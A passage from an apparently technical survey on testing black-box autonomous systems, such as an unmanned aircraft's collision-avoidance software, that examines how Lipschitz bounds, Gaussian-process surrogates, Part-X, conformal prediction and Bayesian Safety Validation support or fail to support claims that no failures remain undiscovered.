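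In the fourth problem, the same aircraft tries to escape a pursuer that follows a fixed path, and the search verifies that the pursuer always comes close enough to capture it. Adding more pursuers wouldn't increase the number of runs, because only the evader has disturbances. Cheng and Kumar acknowledge that their conditions are conservative and require very fine sampling for most practical problems.

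### Measuring how trajectories spread

Much of the conservatism comes from assuming that every gap grows at the fastest possible rate. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, instead estimate the rate separately for each stretch of a simulation. They use a *discrepancy function*, an upper limit on the distance between two trajectories at any time, given their starting states. The limit must shrink to zero as the starting states approach each other.

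The tester simulates from the center of a cell of starting states and widens the trajectory into a tube using the discrepancy function. If the tube avoids every unsafe state, the whole cell is safe. If it only partly overlaps the unsafe states, the tester splits the cell. Fan and Mitra's procedure always finishes if the system is safe by some margin.

One of the paper's examples is a system that oscillates forever. Its Lipschitz constant is 3, so the simplest limit allows a gap to grow by a factor of e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, in five seconds. Using the local rate lowers that factor to e⁵, about 148. After a change of coordinates, the limit is a factor of √3, however long the system runs.

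For changing disturbances, Fan and Mitra build on *Proofs from simulations and modular annotations* (Huang and Mitra, 2014), which also limits the effect of a difference between two input signals. One simulation in calm air can then cover every sequence of gusts up to some strength. The tube widens quickly, though, because Fan and Mitra's formula adds one half to the growth rate. Even if neighboring trajectories keep a constant distance, the growth factor reaches 12 after five seconds. The method also needs the derivatives of the equations of motion, which a black-box tester doesn't have.

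In *DRYVR*, Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) learn the discrepancy function from simulations instead. They assume that the gap between two trajectories grows at most like $Ce^{rt}$ and fit *C* and *r* to pairs of simulated trajectories. Within a few minutes, their tool either verified driving scenarios such as overtaking and merging or found failures in them. When they fitted the function to more than 20 trajectories, it held for over 99.9% of the points in 1,000 new trajectories.

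The safety proof requires the function to hold everywhere, and the exceptions could be the trajectories that lead to a failure. The stated sample size, (1/ε) ln(1/δ), is also too low, because it comes from the minimum-volume formula, which doesn't apply to a function fitted to the same sample. For an error of 1% at 95% confidence, that formula gives 300 samples, but the standard result for fitting two numbers this way requires 473. The samples must also be independent, and points on the same trajectory are not.

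DryVR reduces the number of disturbance parameters by describing each vehicle's behavior as a short list of maneuvers. For example, a car might cruise and then brake hard at some time within a known interval. The tester must know this list and be able to start the simulator from chosen states in each maneuver. The model does not cover a driver who steers differently every tenth of a second.

### Replacing signals with directions

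In *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) ask how far a disturbance can push the state in a given direction by a given time. Under their assumptions, the worst disturbance is always at the edge of its allowed range, and an initial direction is enough to calculate it for the whole scenario. The tester can therefore sample initial directions instead of a disturbance at each time step. The space of directions has *n* − 1 dimensions for *n* state variables, however many time steps there are.

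The resulting trajectories outline the convex hull of all reachable states, the smallest convex set that contains them. If this hull, enlarged by a proven error bound, contains no unsafe states, no disturbance in the allowed range causes a failure.

Lew and colleagues used 1,000 directions to calculate the hull for a system with two state variables and a neural network controller. They then ran 100,000 random disturbance sequences, and every trajectory stayed inside the hull. Estimates from random sampling alone were orders of magnitude less accurate, because the sampled trajectories stayed far from the boundary. A tester who has seen no failures under random gusts may therefore have tested nothing close to the worst case.

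The method requires smooth equations of motion, their derivatives and a disturbance that enters the equations linearly. A black-box tester can't use it for the avoidance software, but could use it for a part of the system whose equations are known. Lew and colleagues say that accurate results are still difficult to get for systems with many state variables, and that the convex hull can be much larger than the set it encloses.

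### Probabilistic guarantees for whole trajectories

Other recent methods treat the system as a black box and give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof of safety. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, sample complete trajectories and fit a set of states for each time step. They bound the probability that a new trajectory leaves these sets at any time during the scenario. If the sets contain no unsafe states, this also bounds the probability of failure.

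The bound depends on how the tester draws the disturbances. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) assigns probability distributions to the starting states and the disturbances. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a maritime case study, takes its disturbance distribution from experimental data. Using measured data is more convincing than drawing a disturbance independently at every time step, because measured wind and waves include sustained disturbances.

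Pantazis and Chong also calculate how much the guarantee weakens if the distribution changes after testing, as long as the change is small in *Wasserstein distance*, roughly the average distance trajectories must move to turn one distribution into the other. That could cover slightly rougher weather than the tester measured, but a deliberate opponent can shift the distribution much further.

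## Guarantees from statistical models of the safety margin

A Lipschitz bound has to allow for the fastest the margin could change anywhere in the cube, which is why the proofs need so many runs. A statistical model needs only an assumption about how fast the margin typically changes, but it gives probabilities instead of proofs. The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*, where the tester treats the unknown margin as one function drawn at random from a large family and uses the runs to work out which functions are still plausible.

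### Predicting the margin between runs

A Gaussian process has a mean μ, a standard deviation τ and a rule for how strongly the margins of two scenarios are correlated. For one parameter, a common rule is

$$\text{corr}\big(g(x),g(x')\big)=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where ℓ is the *length scale*. Scenarios one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and scenarios three length scales apart have a correlation of 0.01.

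After some runs, the predicted margin at an untested scenario *x* and the standard deviation of that prediction are

$$\hat g(x)=\mu+r^{\top}R^{-1}(\mathbf{g}-\mu), \qquad s(x)=\tau\sqrt{1-r^{\top}R^{-1}r}.$$

Here **g** lists the measured margins, *R* contains their correlations with one another, and *r* contains their correlations with the margin at *x*. At a tested scenario, the prediction equals the measured margin and *s* is zero. The formula for *s* doesn't contain the measured margins, so once the tester has fixed τ and ℓ, the stated uncertainty depends only on where the runs are, as dispersion does.

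The length scale replaces the Lipschitz constant as the main assumption. At any point, the slope of a function from this family has a standard deviation of τ/ℓ. With τ = 1, that is 3.3 for a length scale of 0.3 and 20 for a length scale of 0.05. These are typical slopes rather than upper bounds like L, so the true margin may be steeper in places.

Suppose the aircraft's tester varies only the sensor delay and makes eleven runs, 0.1 apart in the scaled range. Every run has a margin of 1, and the tester sets μ = 1 and τ = 1. The predicted margin is then 1 everywhere, whatever the length scale. The table gives the uncertainty at 0.45, halfway between two runs. The table also includes a second correlation rule, $\exp(-|x-x'|/\ell)$, which describes much rougher functions.

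| Correlation rule | Length scale | Standard deviation | Lower end of 95% range | Chance of failure at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.3 | 0.000004 | 1.00 | practically zero |
| Squared distance | 0.05 | 0.59 | −0.15 | 4.4% |
| Plain distance | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.7% |
| Plain distance | 0.05 | 0.87 | −0.71 | 13% |

Every row uses the same runs and margins. Shortening the length scale from 0.3 to 0.05 changes the result from near certainty that there is no failure to a real possibility of one. Changing the rule has the same effect to a lesser degree. Suppose the software fails whenever the scaled delay is between 0.42 and 0.48. All eleven runs pass, and a tester who used the model in the first row would regard this fault as impossible, although it covers 6% of the range.

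Testers usually estimate some of these numbers from the runs, which can make the problem worse. If all eleven margins equal 1, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of τ is zero, so the fitted model has no uncertainty anywhere, whatever its length scale.

The last column gives the chance that one particular scenario fails. A completeness claim depends on the chance that at least one scenario fails, which is larger. In the second row, each of the ten midpoints has about a 4.4% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one fails is more than a third.

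With several parameters, a common choice is to multiply the correlations for the individual parameters. For the aircraft's 4,096-run grid and the first correlation rule, a length scale of 0.3 in every parameter gives a standard deviation of 13% of τ at the center of the cube, where 64 cells meet. With a length scale of 0.05, the standard deviation there is practically equal to τ, so the runs provide almost no information about that scenario.

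### How Part-X divides the scenario space

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, use many small Gaussian processes to sort a scenario space into safe and failing parts. The team wanted an algorithm that would support a conclusion even when it finds no failure. It works as follows:

1. Cut every undecided subregion into equal parts, usually two, along a randomly chosen parameter.
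2. Make sure each part has a minimum number of runs, spread by a Latin hypercube. Then add runs one at a time where the model gives the best prospect of a margin lower than any found so far in that part.
3. Fit a separate Gaussian process to the runs in each part.
4. Estimate the lowest and highest plausible margins in each part, using a range such as 95% around the prediction.
5. Classify the part as satisfying if its lowest plausible margin is above zero, and as violating if its highest is below zero. Otherwise return to step 1.

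The algorithm still uses some runs on classified parts, mainly where their models give failure a higher probability, and reopens a part if the new runs cast doubt on its class. It stops when it has used up the budget or no undecided part is large enough to cut. The tester gets a map of the scenario space and an estimated *failure volume*.

Fitting a separate model to each subregion suits software that switches between maneuvers, because the safety margin can jump from one subregion to the next and each model can have its own length scale. A single Gaussian process with one length scale would smooth over such a jump.

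The classification in steps 4 and 5 is less cautious than it looks, because each 95% range covers the margin at one scenario, not the lowest margin in a whole subregion. If the mean and all eleven margins in the second row of the table were 1.2 instead of 1, the lower limit would be above zero at every midpoint, so the whole range would count as satisfying. Yet the model would imply a chance of almost one in five that at least one midpoint fails.

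Part-X also estimates the lowest plausible margin by searching the model at random points several times and averaging the minimums. A sampled minimum can't be below the model's true minimum, so this step tends to make a subregion look safer than its model implies, although the rule subtracts a small allowance for variation between searches.

### What Part-X assumes

The theorems in Pedrielli and colleagues rest on five stated assumptions:

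- The scenario space is compact, as the aircraft's cube is.
- The margin is locally smooth, meaning that the space divides into subregions of positive volume and the margin is smooth inside each.
- The tester knows τ and the length scales.
- The first runs produce a Gaussian process that passes cross-validation, a test in which the model predicts runs left out of the fit.
- The margin is bounded.

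The assumption of local smoothness doesn't exclude small pockets of failure, because a subregion can have any positive volume, however small. The margin can therefore be smoothly positive almost everywhere and smoothly negative in one tiny ball between the runs. Cross-validation can't exclude such a pocket either, because it uses only the existing runs.

The pocket becomes unlikely only if the tester treats the margin as a draw from a Gaussian process with known τ and ℓ. Almost all the evidence against undiscovered pockets therefore comes from the third assumption. In the experiments, the algorithm estimated τ from the runs, so the theorems don't quite apply to the program the team tested.

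### Whether the theorems support the guarantee

Here, a classification is "within tolerance" if at most a fraction ε of the volume classified as satisfying actually fails, and at most a fraction ε of the volume classified as violating actually passes. The first two theorems in Pedrielli and colleagues give lower bounds on the probability that the misclassified volume is small. Both assume that the classification has been within tolerance at every iteration so far, so on their own they show only that the error is probably small if it is already small.

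A later result, Lemma 6, is supposed to remove this condition by bounding the probability that the classification stays within tolerance. The proof is by induction. At the start the algorithm hasn't classified anything, so there is no error. The proof then has to show that if the classification is within tolerance up to one iteration, it probably remains so at the next. This step uses two corollaries about the error made in a single iteration, but both assume that the classification is within tolerance at that same iteration, so the argument is circular.

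Theorem 3 uses Lemma 6 to drop the condition. Theorem 4 uses the same lemma but keeps the condition. The 2021 proof doesn't establish an unconditional guarantee, though a better proof might exist.

The proof has another gap at its base. It bounds the error in one subregion with a theorem from learning theory that requires independent random runs, but Part-X chooses its runs by Latin hypercube sampling and a search for low margins.

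Even if the proof were sound, the numbers would be weak. The guaranteed probability is a product with one factor, 1 − δ, for each classified subregion, where

$$\delta=\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(1/\alpha)+2\ln n+1}{n}.$$

Here *n* is the number of runs in the subregion, α is a chosen error level, and *p* is a probability taken from the Gaussian process. With 40 runs, α = 5% and *p* = 1, its most favorable value, δ is 28%. Ten such subregions give a guaranteed probability of only 3.5%. Raising that probability to 95% would take about 4,000 runs in each subregion. The result would limit only the misclassified volume, so a pocket of failures smaller than the tolerated error could remain undiscovered.

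More recent work hasn't settled how far to trust a fitted model. In their 2026 survey, Samari and colleagues class Gaussian processes as *indirect* methods, which fit a model and then verify it. They write that researchers are actively studying the gap between a fitted model and the true system, but that it remains difficult to quantify. They instead organize the field around guarantees that come from random sampling, Lipschitz bounds and structural properties such as monotonicity.

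### Three test functions and an F-16

Pedrielli and colleagues first tried Part-X on three standard functions of two variables, counting values below zero as failures. They repeated each campaign 50 times, with a budget of 5,000 runs each time. The table shows the areas they reported, converted to shares of the square input region.

| Function | Failing share by random sampling | Estimate from the Gaussian processes | Violating and undecided boxes together |
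|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 40.65% | 40.70% | 47.5% |
| Goldstein–Price | 7.55% | 7.60% | 29.4% |
| Himmelblau | 17.03% | 17.67% | 32.0% |

The Gaussian-process estimates are close to the random-sampling values, but the third, for Himmelblau's function, is off by more than its stated uncertainty suggests. Its estimated area of 17.67 differs from the random-sampling value by 0.64, while its standard error is only about 0.0001. The standard error measures how well the 50 repetitions agree with one another, and they can all share the same bias. In a master's thesis, *Inside the Box*, Khandait (2022) reran the three functions and got 17.65 to 17.80 for Himmelblau, depending on how cautiously the model counted failures, and the random-sampling value is outside that range too.

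These functions test how well Part-X locates the boundary of a large failure region. The smallest failing set fills 7.5% of its square, so a few dozen random runs would almost certainly have hit it.

In the second, harder experiment, the team tested a simulated F-16 with an automatic ground-avoidance system, varying the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. A run failed if the aircraft hit the ground within 15 seconds. They repeated the experiment at several starting altitudes, with 50 Part-X campaigns of 5,000 runs each, and compared these with 250,000 uniform random runs.

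| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X campaigns that found a failure | Random campaigns that found a failure | Lowest margin found by Part-X (feet) | Part-X failure volume (millionths) | Random failure volume (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | −38.5 | 687 | 679 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | −0.45 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | −0.25 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | −0.04 | 3.3 | 0 |
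| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | 0 | 0 |

The volumes in Pedrielli and colleagues' table can't be shares of the scenario space. At 2,338 feet, 15 random campaigns found failures, so at least 15 of the 250,000 runs failed, or 60 millionths. The table gives 2.3 millionths, probably in cubic radians.

Part-X found small failure regions more often than random sampling did. At 2,338.4 feet it found failures that 250,000 random runs had missed, but 46 of its 50 campaigns missed them too. Its average estimate of the failure volume hardly changes between that altitude, where failures certainly exist, and 2,338.5 feet, where nobody found any. A tester whose campaign found no failures couldn't have told from that average which of the two cases applied.

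Pedrielli and colleagues suggest interpreting the failure volume as the probability that a failing input exists, but these are different quantities. At 2,338.4 feet, four campaigns found failures, so the probability that a failing input exists is 100%, however small the failure volume is.

The F-16 problem also suits a model of the margin. The lowest margin rises by almost exactly one foot for every extra foot of starting altitude, so as altitude increases, the failure region appears to shrink smoothly to nothing at the bottom of a dip in the margin. A search that follows falling margins will move toward that region.

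Khandait describes the opposite case. A simulated machine with two modes starts somewhere in a square, and the starts that lead to failure all lie in a box that fills 0.25% of the area. Starts along the bottom of the square have low margins, but none of them fails. With 300 runs per campaign, uniform random sampling found a failure in 17 of 50 campaigns, while PySOAR, a search guided by a Gaussian process, found one in 11. The difference could be chance, but the model gave no advantage here. A version given information about the machine's modes succeeded in 39 campaigns, though it was no longer testing a black box.

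### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee that holds even if the model is wrong. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) applies it to safety margins. The tester draws scenarios independently, fits any regression model to their margins, and obtains a number *d* such that the true margin of a new random scenario is within *d* of the model's prediction with probability at least 1 − ε.

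In the simplest version, the aircraft's tester fits a surrogate to 5,000 of the random runs and uses it to predict the other 5,000. They sort the 5,000 prediction errors by size and take the 4,951st smallest as *d*. The next random scenario's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 5,001 errors, so it exceeds *d* with a probability of at most 50/5,001, just under 1%. This bound holds however badly the surrogate fits, but a poor fit makes *d* large, and the tester can then conclude very little.

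The tester can apply this to one subregion at a time. If the lowest prediction in a subregion is 0.5 and *d* is 0.3, a new random scenario there has a margin of at least 0.2 with 99% probability. Pedrielli and colleagues describe the method as keeping subregions that can be confidently classified as safe, eliminating those that can be confidently classified as unsafe, and splitting the rest. They object that the tester has to choose the sampling distribution in advance and that this choice can affect how well the method works.

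*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* takes the range of predicted margins over the whole parameter space and widens it by an error allowance *d*. The probability still refers to one random scenario, so the true margin can fall outside the range in a share ε of the space. A tester who measures errors on 5,000 runs and sets *d* to the largest one can lower ε to 1/5,001, or 0.02%. That is close to the 0.03% from the zero-failure formula, and both methods can miss a smaller pocket of failures.

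### Almost safe sets

In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) argue that developers need to know which situations lead to failure, which a failure rate leaves out. They look for a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. If that set contains no collisions, a system that starts anywhere in it stays safe indefinitely.

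A finite sample can't prove this for every state, so they use a weaker property. They cover the set with small boxes, each with a central state, and call the system *almost safe* in the set if at most a share ε of these central states lead out of the covered area at the next step. The theorem requires independent starting states and no collision in any run. The zero-failure formula gives the number of runs needed for a given ε and confidence. In the theorem as printed, the runs are checked only for collisions. Unless the set includes every collision-free state, the tester also has to check that the runs never leave the set.

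The bound applies only to the state at the center of each box. Extending it to the rest of a box, even a very small one, requires an assumption about how quickly the behavior changes inside the box.

The value of ε also does not limit the probability of failure per encounter. The theorem allows runs as short as two steps. If 0.1% of the central states lead out of the set, and every long encounter eventually passes through one of them, then every long encounter leaves the set. The system still counts as almost safe at ε = 0.1%.

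Weng and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the largest safe set, whose probability of success approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. They assume that the tester can observe all relevant states, control the other traffic, and keep the tested software unchanged.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

Bayesian Safety Validation, the method of Moss and colleagues, estimates a failure probability without giving a bound. It fits a Gaussian process with a fixed length scale of about 0.9 to the pass or fail result of each run, using the rougher correlation rule from the table above. Each round adds three runs. One explores where the model is uncertain, one refines the edge of a predicted failure region, and one samples a likely failure. At the end, the tester evaluates the model on a fine grid and adds up the operating probability of every grid point where it predicts failure:

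$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{model predicts failure at }x_i\}}{\sum_i p(x_i)}.$$

A pocket that the model doesn't predict adds nothing to the sum.

The method is very efficient when its model has found the important regions. On three test problems with two parameters each, estimates from 999 runs differed from the true failure probability by 0.1% to 0.7%, compared with 5% to 26% when the same model was fitted to uniform random runs. For the neural network that detects runways, 571 of 999 runs failed, and the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. Drawing 999 random runs from the same operating conditions would have produced about six failures. Moss and colleagues reported that their work was supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

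They also tested what happens without exploration, on a problem with two separate square failure regions and a budget of 90 runs. A search that only refined the edges of predicted regions found failures in 41% of its runs, but its estimate of the failure probability was wrong by 94%. The most likely failure it found was about a tenth as likely as the one found by the full method, so it had probably found only the less likely square. Its model still matched the true system on 96% of the scenario space. Using all three kinds of run reduced the error of the estimate to 3.6%.

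| Method | What is random | What the tester assumes | What the result bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-X | The margin function and the choice of runs | Known τ and length scales, local smoothness | The misclassified volume, if someone repairs the proof |
| Conformal prediction | The runs and the next scenario | Independent draws from one distribution | The chance that the next margin is more than *d* from its prediction |
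| Almost safe set | The starting states | Independent starts, observable states, unchanged software | The share of central states that lead out of the set |
| Bayesian Safety Validation | The failure model and some of the runs | A fixed correlation rule and a model of operating conditions | Nothing; it gives an estimate |

### An accurate estimate with an undiscovered pocket

Suppose the aircraft's tester varies only relative height and sensor delay, and uses Bayesian Safety Validation with 999 runs. The software has one large failure region, which real encounters enter 0.2% of the time, and the model maps it perfectly. The software also fails in a separate square 0.04 wide, which fills 0.16% of the scenario space. Real encounters fall in this square a hundred times less often than uniform samples would, or 0.0016% of the time.

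A third of the runs, 333, are for exploration. Even if they formed a perfect grid, they would be about 0.055 apart, and the pocket would fit between them. The other runs cluster around the known region. If every run misses the pocket, the model predicts passes throughout it and estimates a failure probability of 0.2%. The true probability is 0.2016%.

The estimate is less than 1% too low, which is about the same error the method had on its test problems. It would also look stable, because more runs near the known region would barely change it.

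## Checking the assumption and judging a claim of completeness

Runs that miss a pocket of failures also miss the evidence that the tester's assumption is wrong. A failure region smaller than the assumed minimum volume, or narrower than the assumed minimum width, refutes the assumption only if a run lands in it. Likewise, if a surrogate wrongly predicts passes throughout a pocket, only a run inside that pocket can reveal the error. The Lipschitz constant L may seem easier to check, since every pair of runs gives some information about how fast the margin changes.

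### The steepest slope in the log

Call the difference between two runs' margins, divided by the distance between the runs, their *slope*. L has to be at least as large as every slope, so the steepest slope in the log is a lower limit on L:

$$\hat L = \max_{i\neq j}\frac{|g(x_i)-g(x_j)|}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert_\infty}\le L.$$

One pair of runs with a slope of 6 between them refutes an assumed L of 4. But Keslin (2026) points out in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that nobody can estimate an upper limit on L without sampling every scenario, because L depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the space.

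The steepest slope between recorded runs can be far below the true L. Suppose every margin on the aircraft's 4,096-run grid is at least 0.5, and the steepest slope between any two runs is 4. If L were 4, the balls around the runs would cover the cube and prove that it contains no failures. But suppose the margin falls from 1 to −0.1 within 0.05 of the cube's center, where the nearest runs are 0.125 away. This dip has a slope of 22, but no run is inside it, so the log and its steepest slope stay the same. A dip half as wide would have a slope of 44 and leave the same log. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) makes the general point that a single pair of points can push L arbitrarily high in a function nearly constant everywhere else.

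The failing scenario at the center shows that L = 4 is false, because the slope between it and the nearest run is too steep. But the tester would have to run that scenario to find this out, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

Random runs do little better. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, round the steepest slope up to the next value on a preset list, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They prove that after *t* independent uniform runs, the rounded value is large enough with a probability of at least

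$$1-(1-\Gamma)^{\lfloor t/2\rfloor}.$$

Here Γ is the share of all pairs of scenarios whose slope exceeds the value just below the correct one on the list. This is the minimum-volume formula with pairs in place of scenarios, and the tester doesn't know Γ. In the example, a pair can have a slope above 4 only if at least one of its scenarios is in the dip, which fills a millionth of the cube. There is a 99% chance that ten thousand random runs all miss the dip, which makes the estimate too low. Malherbe and Vayatis also show that the number of runs needed to estimate L grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

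### Limits from physics and from code

A limit that comes from physics doesn't depend on the runs, so a missed pocket can't distort it. Suppose the unmanned aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. If a longer sensor delay only made the same climb start later, the difference of about a second between the shortest and longest delays would change the aircraft's height by at most 53 feet. The margin would change by at most 0.53, so L = 0.53 would be enough for this parameter.

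But the delay could also change which maneuver the software chooses. Suppose an intruder in level flight is 1,067 feet above the aircraft and will pass directly overhead in 20 seconds. If the aircraft descends at its maximum rate, it stays at least 1,067 feet below the intruder, and the margin is at least 9.7. If it climbs at that rate, it reaches the intruder's height just as the intruder arrives, and the margin is −1. If the software commands a descent for delays just below some value and a climb for delays just above it, the margin drops by more than 10 at that value. The tester can use physics to limit how the aircraft could respond to a command, but not to determine which command the software will give.

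A tester who can read the code or a neural network's weights may be able to calculate a true upper limit. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) compare such calculations with sampling in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*. In a test with layers of 64 neurons and a 60-second time limit, an exact method could handle three layers, a method that calculates an upper limit nine, and their own sampling method eleven. But sampling can give only a lower limit. On one of the larger digit-recognition networks, the calculated upper limit was at least 356% above the sampled value. Nobody knew the exact value for that network, so error in either number could account for much of the gap.

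Even an exact constant for a network wouldn't be the L that the aircraft's tester needs, because the network steers the aircraft many times during an encounter and small differences can grow at every step.

### Estimating L from samples

The simplest remedy is a safety factor. The Strongin estimator, a classic version that Maderbacher and colleagues mention, multiplies the steepest observed slope by some *r* greater than 1. *r* would have to be at least 5.5 for the dip at the center of the cube and at least 11 for the dip half as wide. Nothing in the log would justify choosing either number. If every run has the same margin, the estimate is zero whatever the factor. A larger factor also requires more runs, because a higher L needs a finer grid.

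In 1996, Wood and Zhang proposed extrapolating from the observed slopes to the steepest one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) still recommends their method for data collected in advance:

1. Draw *n* pairs of data points and record the steepest slope among them.
2. Repeat this *m* times to get *m* maximum slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard curve for the maximum of many samples when that maximum has a ceiling.
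4. Use the ceiling of the fitted curve as the estimate of L.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to image classifiers. Its CLEVER score estimates how much an image can change before the classifier's answer could change. The score is the classifier's margin for that image divided by an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. That estimate uses gradients, which are easy to compute from the network's weights, instead of slopes between pairs. Each estimate takes 500 batches of 1,024 gradients. A tester of the unmanned aircraft would have to approximate each gradient with seven runs, so the same estimate would take about 3.6 million simulations.

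The fitted curve passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for nearly all images, which Weng and colleagues took as support for the estimates. But on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, one type of attack succeeded on up to 25% of images with a change smaller than the score. That is impossible if the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant is high enough. The Inception-v3 errors were fairly small, and the figure for the other two large networks was 4% or less. Wood and Zhang's own method, designed for functions of one variable, did much worse. On one small digit-recognition network, it put the average safe change at 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an attack succeeded with an average change of 0.22.

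The goodness-of-fit test couldn't have detected a rare steep region. If such a region fills a ten-millionth of the sampled space, there is a 95% chance that none of the 512,000 gradients comes from it, and the curve then fits the rest of the space well.

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a sensitive network, rounding each input to one of a fixed set of values. The gradient is zero on every step, so the sampled gradients suggest that the network never changes its answer. To satisfy the Lipschitz condition, he replaces the jumps with narrow ramps. As the ramps get narrower, their slope rises and the chance of sampling one falls, and the tester gets no warning. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that sampling many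 perturbed images probably escapes a small region with misleading gradients. That doesn't help when the staircase covers the whole input range, and the paper acknowledges that networks with such layers need separate treatment.

The objection still applies to recent work on controlling unknown systems. *Spatiotemporal Tubes based Control of Unknown Multi-Agent Systems for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks* (2025) estimates L with a method that reaches the true value only as the number of samples goes to infinity. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) has the same limitation and adds that an estimate from finite data typically comes with a confidence level. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes that L is known and calls this reasonable because many methods can estimate it, including Wood and Zhang's.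 Its guarantee is deterministic when L is correct, but a tester who uses an estimate no longer has that guarantee.

Samari and colleagues note that some finite L exists whenever the relevant function is locally Lipschitz and the space is bounded and closed, but a proof needs the value of L. Bachoc and colleagues write that their lower bound suggests certifying algorithms can't adapt to an unknown L at all.

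The tester can avoid estimating L by reporting the largest L for which the log would be a proof:

$$L_{\max}=\min_x\,\max_i\,\frac{g(x_i)}{\lVert x-x_i\rVert_\infty}.$$

If every margin on the 4,096-run grid is 0.5, this number is 4. If an engineer knows that relative height alone can require an L of 20, they can see that the proof doesn't apply to this aircraft.

### Checks that can refute an assumption

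A tester can use *bisection* to look for a jump between two neighboring runs with different outcomes. Suppose the runs differ by 0.25 in sensor delay and have margins of 2 and 3, so the slope between them is 4. The tester runs the scenario halfway between them, keeps the half with the larger difference in margin, and repeats. The kept half has at least half the difference over half the distance, so the slope can't fall. If the margin changes evenly, the slope stays at 4. If the margin is flat except for a jump of 1, the slope doubles with each run and reaches 4,096 after ten. The tester can't tell a jump from a very steep ramp, but either refutes L = 4.

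Passing this check shows only that the tested scenarios on one line are consistent with L. The check also starts from runs with different results, but the runs on either side of a pocket may have the same result. In the earlier example, the fault occurred at delays between 0.39 and 0.62 seconds and both neighbors had a margin of 2, so the tester would have no particular reason to run the failing scenario halfway between them. Running the midpoint between every two neighboring grid points would take 18,432 runs and would expose this fault, but not the dip at the center of the cube, which is at least 0.125 from every midpoint.

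Another check is to draw fresh independent scenarios after the search has ended and the tester has fixed the software and the value of L. A fresh run at *x* can refute L even if it passes, because the earlier runs imply that its margin is at least

$$\max_i\left(g(x_i)-L\lVert x-x_i\rVert_\infty\right).$$

Suppose the tester makes 2,000 fresh runs, and none fails or has a margin below this limit. The tester can then conclude from the minimum-volume formula, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.15% of the cube fails and that the limit is wrong in less than 0.15% of it, even if the assumed L is wrong. This makes fresh runs more useful than the other checks, which can refute an assumption but don't give a guarantee when the system passes. But 2,000 fresh runs would still miss the dip at the center 99.8% of the time.

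A tester who relies on a surrogate can check its predictions on *held-out runs*, the runs left out when fitting it. If the surrogate gives a 95% range for each margin, about 100 of 2,000 held-out margins should fall outside their ranges. If 300 do, its ranges are too narrow. A count of 100 means the ranges are about right on average, although all 100 might come from the most dangerous part of the space.

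The result also depends on how the tester chose the held-out runs. If they come from an adaptive search, they mostly test the model in the regions the search sampled, where the model also has the most data. Independent held-out runs test the model across the whole space, but they can't reveal a pocket of failures that every run missed.

### Software with several modes

Once bisection has revealed a switch between two maneuvers, the tester can assume that L holds within each mode rather than everywhere. A passing run then rules out failure only in the part of its ball that belongs to the same mode, so the tester has to know where the modes meet.

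That takes many runs. With six parameters, the boundary between two modes is typically a five-dimensional surface. Locating it by bisection along lines 0.1 apart in the other five parameters takes about 100,000 lines, with several runs on each. Even then, the boundary could bend between the lines. Part-X, the algorithm of Pedrielli and colleagues, avoids this search but depends on its fitted models.

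A mode that never appeared in the log is harder to handle because the tester doesn't know to look for its boundary. For example, the software might discard the sensor track for one narrow combination of speed and bearing. If the developers supply a list of modes and the conditions that trigger them, the tester can cover each mode separately. The completeness claim then depends on that list as well as on the runs.

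### When repeated runs differ

So far this section has assumed a deterministic simulator. Many simulators add random sensor noise or random behavior by other traffic, so the same scenario may pass once and fail the next time, and a single pass doesn't show that it is safe. The tester has to redefine a failure region, for example as a connected set of scenarios that each fail with a probability of at least *q*.

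If *q* is 10%, the tester needs 29 passing runs of a scenario to rule out a failure probability that high with 95% confidence. Running each of the grid's 4,096 scenarios 29 times takes 118,784 runs. If all of them pass, a failure region 0.25 wide could still exist, but the chance of seeing no failures would then have been at most 5%.

Random sampling doesn't need repeats. If a region fills a share *p* of the cube and every scenario in it fails with probability *q* or more, each random run fails with a probability of at least *pq*. The chance that N runs all pass is therefore at most

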